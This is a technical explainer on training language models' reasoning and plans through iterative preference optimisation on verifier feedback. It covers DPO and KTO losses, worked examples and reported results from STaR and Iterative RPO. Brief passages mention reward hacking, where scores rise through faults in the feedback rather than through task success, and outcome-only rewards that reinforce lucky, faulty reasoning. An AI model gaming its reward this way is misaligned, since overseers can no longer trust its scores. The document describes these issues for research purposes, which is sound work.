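# Training a language model's reasoning and plans by iterative preference optimisation on task feedback

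## What is trained, and what the method needs

Iterative preference optimisation on task feedback improves a language model using text the model itself has produced. Researchers set the model a task, such as a mathematics problem or a chore in a simulated house, and sample several attempts. A program checks the result of each attempt. Training then raises the probability of the successful attempts relative to the failed ones, and the improved model generates the attempts for the next cycle. The method needs tasks whose results a program can check and a model that already succeeds at some of them, but nobody has to write solutions or mark individual steps.

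### The model as a policy

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in the standard terms of reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from rewards. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state, which for a language model is its distribution over the next token.

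The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. A three-token answer with token probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. Such products shrink quickly. For 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the product is about seven in ten billion. Practitioners therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In the three-token example, the log-probabilities are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223, which sum to −1.02. One pass of the model over a finished text gives this sum. The sum is differentiable in the model's weights, so training can raise or lower the probability of any particular text.

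Sampling has its own setting, the temperature $\tau$. The sampling program raises each token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these stay the same at temperature 1, become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and become 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. Near zero, the program picks only the most probable token, which practitioners call greedy decoding.

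### Intermediate tokens, and why they are hard to supervise

Models tend to do better on many kinds of problem if they write something before they answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the neutral name "intermediate tokens" for this text; when it consists of reasoning steps, the usual name is chain of thought. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, has one about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell altogether? A model might write:

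> Half of 48 is 24, so she sold 24 clips in May. 48 + 24 = 72. Final answer: 72.

The two calculations are the intermediate tokens. The whole output, answer included, is a trace.

Plans are intermediate tokens too. ALFWorld, a simulator that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, built for household tasks, accepts typed commands such as "go to" or "take". One of its tasks, which *Multi²* (2026) gives as an example, is to clean a spatula and put it on the dining table. A model might begin with a plan:

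> Look for a spatula in the drawers and on the countertops. Take it to the sink and wash it. Then carry it to the dining table and put it down.

After writing a plan, the agent issues commands, and the simulator prints a line of text after each one, "Nothing happens" if the command failed. The simulator prints nothing in response to the plan itself. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines a thought as language that doesn't change the environment and so produces no observation. If the agent plans to wash the spatula in the fridge, it gets no feedback on that mistake until it tries to carry out the plan.

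Intermediate tokens are hard to supervise. An answer key shows whether 72 is right, and the simulator can detect whether a clean spatula is on the table, but neither shows which line of reasoning or plan would have served the model best. Asking people to write out their reasoning is expensive, and there is little existing material to collect because, as *Thinking LLMs* (2024) notes, people usually leave their thoughts out of what they write. It is also unclear whether human thoughts are the kind a model can use. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) adds that imitating human traces limits a model's performance to the level of the examples.

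Some evidence suggests that human-written reasoning is a poor training target. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had 20 crowdworkers rank justifications for correct answers to commonsense questions. The crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer a trained model's justifications to human-written ones. The researchers took this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, and did not claim that the model reasoned as well as a person.

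Without training, a model's thoughts don't reliably help either. In *Thinking LLMs*, telling an 8-billion-parameter chat model to write its thoughts first lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, from 24.9% to 17.3%. Several rounds of preference optimisation raised it to 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for the same training without a separate thinking part. The judge in those rounds received only the responses, so the training could improve the thoughts only through their effect on the responses.

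Training that judges a reasoning trace only by its final answer can reinforce faulty reasoning. Suppose a model writes that half of 48 is 22 and that 48 plus 22 is 72. The two errors cancel, so the answer matches the key and training makes the faulty trace more probable. Kambhampati and colleagues stress that this kind of training does not guarantee that a trace is correct, and they warn against reading one as a record of human-like thinking.

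### Feedback, reference policy and KL divergence

Environment feedback is any signal that a program computes from what happened in the task, such as a matched answer, a passed test, or a completed purchase. The verifier is the program or model that turns the result into a label or score. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers used fixed rules on mathematics and code, comparing final answers with a key and running programs against test cases. They did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises through faults in the feedback without the task being done.

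The verifier determines how detailed the feedback is. ALFWorld's usual score is all or nothing. A finer measure from ALFRED, the dataset behind ALFWorld, counts separate conditions, so an agent told to put a hot potato on the countertop gets a third of the credit if it puts a cold one there. Either score is available only after a rollout, in which the model continues from a given point to the end of the task.

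Samples are on-policy if they come from the current model, and off-policy if they come from an older version, a different model or a person. The distinction matters because training changes the model, so its old samples gradually stop being typical of its output.

To keep track of that change, the training program holds a frozen model alongside the one it is updating. This is the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the model as it stood at the start of the round. KL divergence measures how far the updated policy has moved from it:

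$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a prompt has just two possible outputs, a right answer and a wrong one. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training changes these to 0.8 for the right answer and 0.2 for the wrong one. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. It would be zero if training had changed nothing. Swapping the two policies gives 0.223, so their order matters. A real model has far too many possible outputs to list, so programs estimate the sum from samples.

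Shen and colleagues write the usual training goal as expected reward minus a penalty for moving away:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$R$ is the verifier's score, and β sets how strongly the policy is pulled towards the reference policy. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.8 increases expected reward by 0.30. At β = 1 the penalty for this move is 0.193, less than the gain, so the move is worthwhile. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.385, more than the gain, and the best move is a smaller one, to about 0.62. The penalty does not distinguish changes the task requires from unneeded changes, which are called drift once they accumulate.

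### Three ways to use the traces

The simplest way to use a batch of labelled traces is to train the model to imitate the successful ones, as STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) does. Zelikman and colleagues had a model generate reasoning and an answer for each training question, then fine-tuned it on the traces whose answers were right. The tuned model generated the traces for the next round, but each fine-tuning run started again from the original model to avoid overfitting. So that questions the model got wrong could also contribute training data, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and added the result to the training data with the hint removed. They called this rationalisation.

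The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, it scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned to answer directly and 73.0% for a model 30 times its size. Without rationalisation it scored 68.8%. On GSM8K it scored 10.7%, up from 5.8% with direct answers. A blind guess on a five-option question is right a fifth of the time, and when it is, the reasoning given with it enters the training set. Sampling at higher temperatures made this problem worse by producing more correct answers with bad reasoning.

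Preference optimisation contrasts successes with failures, usually in preference pairs. For the Natalia problem, the winner could be the trace that ends in 72 and the loser one that stops at 24. A loss such as DPO (direct preference optimisation) widens the gap between their probabilities, measured against the reference policy. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) works similarly but uses single samples marked desirable or undesirable. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared contrast with copying on the same 70-billion-parameter model. The model scored 55.6% on GSM8K initially, 65.2% after one round of copying, and 73.1% after one round of a loss that both contrasts and copies. Plain DPO on the same pairs reached only 61.8%, so contrast outperformed copying only when the two were combined.

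Reinforcement learning in the narrower sense follows the gradient of the expected reward:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Under the formula, the trainer samples traces and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Zelikman and colleagues observe that training only on successful traces is roughly this update with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so failures have no effect. Subtracting the average reward from each trace's reward makes failures count too. If 4 of 16 traces are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right trace gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) builds on this comparison within a group of samples.

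### The cycle

The model at round $t$ is $M_t$, and the starting model is $M_0$. One round of preference optimisation on task feedback goes as follows.

1. Sample several traces from $M_t$ for every training prompt.
2. Run the verifier on each result to label the trace good or bad.
3. Pair good traces with bad ones for the same prompt, or keep them as single labelled samples.
4. Train a copy of $M_t$ to favour the good traces over the bad, with a frozen model, usually $M_t$ itself, as the reference policy. The outcome is $M_{t+1}$.
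5. Go back to the start with $M_{t+1}$ in place of $M_t$.

The starting model must already have some ability, because step 3 can form a pair from a prompt only if at least one sampled attempt succeeds and at least one fails. Pang and colleagues drew 30 samples for each GSM8K problem. With that many, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 26% chance of producing any success at all. Zelikman and colleagues could not get GPT-2, a smaller and older model, to improve even at arithmetic. A model that is right 99% of the time has the opposite problem, with only a 26% chance of producing any failure. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in their last two GSM8K rounds to try to keep getting wrong answers. More varied samples had harmed STaR, but they were useful here because the method learns by contrasting bad traces with good ones. Bad traces that reach the right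 answer by luck can still be counted as winners.

### A short history

Self-training on correct traces came first, with STaR in 2022 and successors such as ReST-EM, which filter a model's samples and fine-tune it on the rest. In 2023 and 2024, researchers began to repeat preference tuning in rounds for chat models, in methods such as Iterative DPO, Self-Rewarding Language Models and SPIN. Pang and colleagues reported that these methods improved general instruction following but did little for reasoning and sometimes harmed it. Their own work in 2024 extended the rounds to reasoning by using answer keys to pick the preferred responses. *DeepSeek-R1* was then trained using GRPO with rule-based rewards, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys replications,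 many of them built on variants of GRPO or of PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. The papers selected for another survey, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), include none on reinforcement learning for reasoning from 2023, 8 from 2024 and 20 from 2025. Preference optimisation in rounds has remained in use alongside GRPO. *LegalDrill* (2026) describes the same loop for legal reasoning in small models, and *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) uses a step-by-step version of DPO rather than GRPO for long reasoning, on the grounds that it is easier to implement and control.

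## The loss functions that learn from good and bad samples

DPO and KTO are loss functions that turn a batch of labelled traces into a number, which training lowers by adjusting the model's weights. Neither needs a separate reward model. DPO is derived from an exact solution to the usual training goal, which is to maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

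### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL divergence is itself an average over samples from $\pi$, so the goal amounts to maximising a single average, where $r(x,y)$ is the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the solution from earlier work:

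$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why $\pi^*$ is best, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

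Substituting this expression into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$ and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is maximised when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each trace's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. At β = 2 the factor is 1.65, which is why the best policy in the earlier example raised the success rate from 50% to about 62%. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which raises a success rate of 1% to 99.6%, but a rate of one in a million to only about 2%.

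Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. DPO avoids the sum by comparing two traces.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns scores into probabilities of winning a comparison. If outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ is

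$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The chance that one output is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

Rafailov and colleagues put the expression for the reward into this formula. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that a program can compute. They then replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, and look for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. The result is easiest to write with a trace's log-ratio, which compares its probability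 now with its probability under the reference policy:

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w) - \beta\rho(y_l)\big)\right]$$

where the expectation is an average over the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues call β times the log-ratio the implicit reward. The gap between the winner's implicit reward and the loser's is the margin.

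At the start of training, the policy and the reference are the same model, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that training with β = 0.1 moves the winner's log-ratio to +2 and the loser's to −3. The winner is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the loser about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss is 0.474. With β = 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is therefore enough to reach the same low loss.

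The gradient shows what one training step does to a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

where $m$ is the margin. Gradient descent goes against the gradient, so it pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets how hard. It starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.38 at the margin of 0.5 in the example. For a pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round, with a margin of −0.5, it is 0.62. The appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* prints this factor with winner and loser swapped, which would push hardest on the pairs already in the right order; the main text has it correctly. The factor matters in practice: Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model's text degenerate.

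They also tested how well DPO achieves high reward while keeping KL divergence from the reference model low, which is the goal its loss is derived from. A GPT-2 model continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier, standing in for the true reward, ranked the continuations. Over 22 training runs of several methods, DPO gave the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It did better than PPO even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly. As with task feedback, a program supplied the labels, but the classifier gave graded scores, whereas an answer key gives only right or wrong.

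A falling loss does not prove that the success rate is rising. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that DPO has no theoretical guarantee linking the two. The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even while the winning trace becomes less probable.

### KTO: one trace at a time

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out to train from single outputs marked desirable or undesirable. They started from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. In that theory people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, each further unit of gain matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. KTO treats a trace's log-ratio as the outcome. With $\rho$ short for $\rho(y)$,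 the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable traces count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs. A desirable trace counts as progress only if its log-ratio exceeds that average. If training just moves the policy further from the reference on all outputs, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves.

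The same two traces have log-ratios of +2 and −3. With β = 0.1, both weights set to 1 and $z_0$ = 1, the good trace has a value of σ(0.1) = 0.525 and a loss of 0.475. The bad trace has a value of σ(0.4) = 0.599 and a loss of 0.401. Both losses started at 0.5, and neither calculation uses the other trace.

Sampling new outputs to measure $z_0$ would be slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a batch with an output written for a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative. This estimate is biased but quick to compute. Hugging Face also estimates the KL term from mismatched pairs in its open-source *KTO Trainer*, and recommends at least four examples per step in the documentation because smaller batches give poor estimates.

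Task results suit KTO well because a verifier's pass or fail is exactly the label it takes. KTO can also use prompts whose attempts all passed or all failed. DPO can't, because it needs a passing and a failing attempt to compare. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half the problems in each batch for this reason when training an 8-billion-parameter model on competition-style mathematics. GRPO can't learn from such problems either, since every attempt's score equals its group's average.

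KTO gains more from those extra prompts when every attempt succeeded, because they supply good traces to reinforce. If every attempt failed, the prompt only supplies text to avoid. Lowering the probability of wrong solutions moves that probability to other outputs, but nothing in the loss directs it towards a correct one. Hugging Face notes that some users have trained successfully with KTO on only good or only bad samples, but recommends a cautious learning rate when all the samples are bad.

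The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, for desirable and undesirable traces, compensate for unequal numbers of passes and fails. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the total weight of the desirable traces between 1 and 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With 1,000 successes and 9,000 failures, $\lambda_U$ could stay at 1 and $\lambda_D$ could be set between 9 and 13.5. Hugging Face's narrower range of 1 to 4/3 would give 9 to 12. The success rate changes as the model improves, so the weights need resetting each round.

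### How KTO compares with DPO

The main experiments in *KTO* used chat data. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models, from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on a mixture of human-feedback datasets, splitting each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable sample for KTO. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the target answers for supervised fine-tuning. When the models had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every size. Without that stage, KTO did better on the three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the two methods did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models.

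A second experiment produced a much larger gap. The researchers trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over UltraFeedback, a chat dataset with AI-generated ratings. They then tested it on standard benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (knowledge across many subjects).

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval | MMLU |
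|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 30.1 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 30.1 | 58.2 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 | 58.6 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 30.7 | 58.0 |

The last row, where KTO saw only one of the two outputs for each prompt, matters most for task feedback. With half the data and no pairs, KTO still beat DPO by 10 points on GSM8K. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it matched or beat DPO even with up to 90% of the desirable examples removed.

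The size of KTO's advantage over DPO is less certain than its direction. KTO's GSM8K score fell to 45.0 with β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, and to 43.0 with $\lambda_D$ at 2 instead of 1, leaving it only 5 and 3 points ahead of DPO. The training labels were also ratings of chat answers, not checks against an answer key. The experiment therefore shows that KTO can learn without paired samples, but not that it would beat DPO by 13 points when a verifier supplies the labels.

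KTO may do well on chat data partly because of how it treats examples that look wrong. Its gradient approaches zero as a trace's log-ratio moves far from $z_0$ in either direction, whereas DPO gives a pair more weight the more badly the policy misorders it. When β times the gap is −5, the factor in DPO's gradient is 0.993 and the corresponding factor in KTO's is 0.007. Ignoring such an example helps if its label is wrong, but if the label is correct and the problem is merely hard, the model misses something it needed to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes over the data to compensate.

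*KTO* recommends the KTO loss for binary feedback, especially when good and bad examples are imbalanced, and DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions. Labels from an answer key fit both descriptions, because they are binary and usually accurate. The choice then probably depends on how many prompts yield no pair of good and bad samples, and on how much can be learned from those prompts. *KTO* concludes that "there is no one HALO that is universally superior", where HALO is its name for the family of losses that includes both KTO and DPO.

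Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, make a different case for scoring traces separately. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, they argue, so being better than another answer is not enough. They replace DPO's comparison with two terms:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The winner now has to rise above its reference probability and the loser has to fall below, whatever the other does. Lin and Han report larger gains in reasoning than with DPO. Their winners, however, were failed traces that a stronger model had corrected, so the result may not carry over to a model that learns only from its own successes.

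DPO can still be a good choice for checkable reasoning. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares it with supervised fine-tuning on logic problems at three model sizes. At 4 billion parameters, both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, DPO alone solved another 25, and fine-tuning alone solved another 8. DPO mainly improved reliability, raising the rate of verified correct results by 4.6 percentage points at 27 billion parameters. This is roughly what the formula for $\pi^*$ predicts, since multiplying the reference policy's probabilities makes existing successes more frequent but adds few new ones.

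### Scoring the reasoning together with the answer

In both losses $y$ is the whole trace. If $c$ is the intermediate tokens and $a$ the answer, then

$$\log \pi(c, a \mid x) = \log \pi(c \mid x) + \log \pi(a \mid x, c)$$

Pang and colleagues use this joint probability for both winner and loser, although their verifier checks only $a$. The sum includes each token's log-probability once, and the gradient multiplies all of them by the same factor. A label on the result therefore changes the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer, and the total change is larger for the reasoning because it has more tokens. If a 200-token trace has a log-ratio of +2, its tokens have become about 1% more probable on average, and only a few of them belong to the answer.

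The loss judges a whole trace by its final result, so it can train thoughts and plans that nobody has labelled, but it also reinforces false steps that happen to lead to the right answer. If a trace reasons well until an error in the last line, the loss makes the good steps less likely too. Over many samples, sound steps should appear more often in preferred traces than in rejected ones, so these errors in credit partly average out. Losses that score each step separately try to remove them directly.

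Pairs do some of this sorting on their own. Suppose both traces for the Natalia problem begin "Half of 48 is 24, so she sold 24 clips in May", after which the winner adds 48 and the loser stops at 24. Lin and Han split such traces into a shared opening $p$ and different endings $s_w$ and $s_l$. The opening contributes the same term to both gradients, so DPO's subtraction cancels it:

$$\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \nabla \log \pi(s_w \mid x, p) - \nabla \log \pi(s_l \mid x, p)$$

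When a winning and a losing trace share an opening, training on the pair teaches the model only from the steps after they diverge. Training on the winning trace alone would also raise the probability of the shared opening, which would make the losing trace more likely too. KTO weights the two traces separately, so their effects on the opening cancel only in part.

Researchers disagree on whether very similar pairs are good training data. Lin and Han create them on purpose by having the stronger model change as little of a failed trace as possible, so that training concentrates on the tokens that decide the result. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) reports that DPO failed on calls to software tools, and attributes the failure to the similarity of good and bad calls in its dataset, which often differed in a single parameter value. One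 possible reason for the difference is that a wrong step in a proof changes the lines after it, whereas a wrong parameter can leave only a single token to learn from.

### Where task feedback strains the assumptions

The Bradley-Terry model assumes a judge who sometimes prefers the output with the lower score, whereas an answer key always ranks the correct output higher. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one output always wins, the model can fit the data only with an infinite gap between the scores. The best policy then gives the losing output a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

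For example, if a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the original goal is met at a margin of exactly 1, the difference between the rewards. At that margin, the right answer has a 73% chance of winning a comparison under the Bradley-Terry model, but in the training data it wins every time, so the DPO loss is still 0.313 and training keeps pushing the two traces apart. With verifier labels, DPO therefore does not settle at the solution from which Rafailov and colleagues derived it. How far the policy moves also depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

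Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a loss called IPO that replaces the logarithm with a squared error around a finite target. For two equally common outputs, one of which always wins, and a penalty strength of 0.1, the target is a difference of 5 between their log-ratios. The pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 has reached that target, so IPO would stop widening the gap, while DPO would continue. KTO does not use the Bradley-Terry model, but like DPO's loss, its loss keeps falling as a good trace gains probability, and the gradient fades.

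The derivation also needs a reference policy that gives every output some probability. A language model technically satisfies this, since it gives no token a probability of exactly zero. Traces sampled from the reference model satisfy it easily, but winners from other sources may barely satisfy it. Pang and colleagues, for example, added the human-written solution to each GSM8K problem's set of winners, so that even problems the model never solved would have one. Suppose such a solution has a log-probability of −300 under the reference policy and training raises it to −280. At β = 0.1, its log-ratio of +20 adds 2 to the margin and the loss drops sharply, but the model will still almost never write that solution.

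Lin and Han guard against this by discarding corrected traces that differ too much from the model's own attempt. Rafailov and colleagues instead adjust the reference policy when they do not have the model that produced the samples. They first fine-tune a model on the winning outputs, then use it as the reference.

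## One round of training and what repeating it gains

Pang and colleagues presented Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization at NeurIPS 2024. Their starting model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, is now several generations old, and grade-school problems are no longer hard for leading models. The work is still a good case to study because the algorithm is short and the researchers tested its parts separately.

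### One round, step by step

Every round used the same roughly 7,500 training problems from GSM8K. For each problem, the researchers sampled N = 30 traces from the current model $M_t$, using a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a last line beginning "Final answer:". A program compared that answer with the key and labelled the trace a winner if the two matched exactly and a loser otherwise.

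Suppose the model gets the Natalia problem right in 27 traces and wrong in 3. Adding the human-written solution gives 28 winners and 3 losers. The program builds K = 10 pairs by going down both lists together, returning to the top of a list when it runs out. The ten pairs contain ten different winners, but one loser appears four times and the other two appear three times each. If all 30 traces had been right, there would have been no losers and the program would have dropped the problem.

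Ten pairs for every problem would make 75,000 pairs. The researchers removed problems that had no wrong traces, removed texts that were too long, and trimmed the total to about 60,000 if it was still larger. This left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs in each round.

The data are not wholly on-policy because they include human solutions, but the method does not depend on those solutions. Accuracy also rose when the researchers ran it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions that comes with no written reasoning.

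Training starts from a copy of $M_t$, with $M_t$ itself frozen as the reference policy. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w) - \beta\rho(y_l)\big) - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the winner. The first term is DPO. The second is the winner's negative log-likelihood per token, which is the usual loss for imitating a text. After trying four values of each setting, the researchers chose α = 1 and β = 0.1.

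Suppose the winner in one Natalia pair has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −8 under $M_t$, or −0.2 per token. The loss starts at 0.893, with 0.693 from the DPO term and 0.2 from the second term. If training raises the winner's log-ratio to +2 and lowers the loser's to −3, the DPO term falls to 0.474. The winner's log-probability rises to −6, so the second term falls to 0.15 and the total to 0.624.

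A round lasted at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs each, a little more than one pass over the data. The researchers picked the stopping point using 1,000 examples held out from the training set, then trained again with those examples included. They did not reuse pairs from earlier rounds.

### Scores and controls

The researchers ran four rounds on GSM8K and three each on ARC-Challenge and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly with greedy decoding. The last three rows show alternatives trained once on the winners or pairs from round 1.

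| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |
| Imitating winners only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Imitating winners, then plain DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |

One round of training did more than make the starting model give its most common answer more consistently. Taking the most common answer among 32 samples from the starting model gives 70.7% accuracy on GSM8K, less than a single greedy answer after round 1. Training with an answer key can reward a correct answer even when a wrong one is more common among the samples, a case in which voting fails. Voting still helped after training, raising the round-4 model's accuracy to 88.7%.

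A second round also brings a second batch of pairs, so its gain might have come from the extra data alone. Pang and colleagues tested this with a single round on twice as many pairs, which scored 74.8%. Two rounds scored 78.0%, so extra pairs explain at most about a third of the 4.9 points that round 2 added. The rest came from updating the model between batches. This control does not separate the benefit of newer traces from that of a newer reference policy, because both change between rounds.

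Imitating the winners, which is one round of STaR, scored well below round 1, so the right traces alone do not account for the improvement. Doubling the data raised the score only to 66.9%. During this imitation training, the log-probabilities of the losers, which were not in the training data, rose almost as much as those of the winners, probably because right and wrong traces share so much text. The human solutions do not account for the improvement either, since fine-tuning on them alone gave 63.5%.

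Plain DPO on the same pairs did worse still. Since DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning, the researchers also tried the two in that order. This gave 60.3%, which suggests that the two have to happen together. The extra term added 11.3 points on GSM8K, 5.3 on MATH and only 2.0 on ARC-Challenge.

### How a winner can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so a pair at −4 and −9 has the same loss as one at +2 and −3. But at −4, the winner is about 55 times less likely than before training. The loser has fallen further, and their lost probability has gone to texts that are not in the data.

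Pang and colleagues found that during plain DPO on GSM8K, the winners' log-probabilities fell even as their gap over the losers kept widening. The fall was steepest in the model first trained to imitate the winners.

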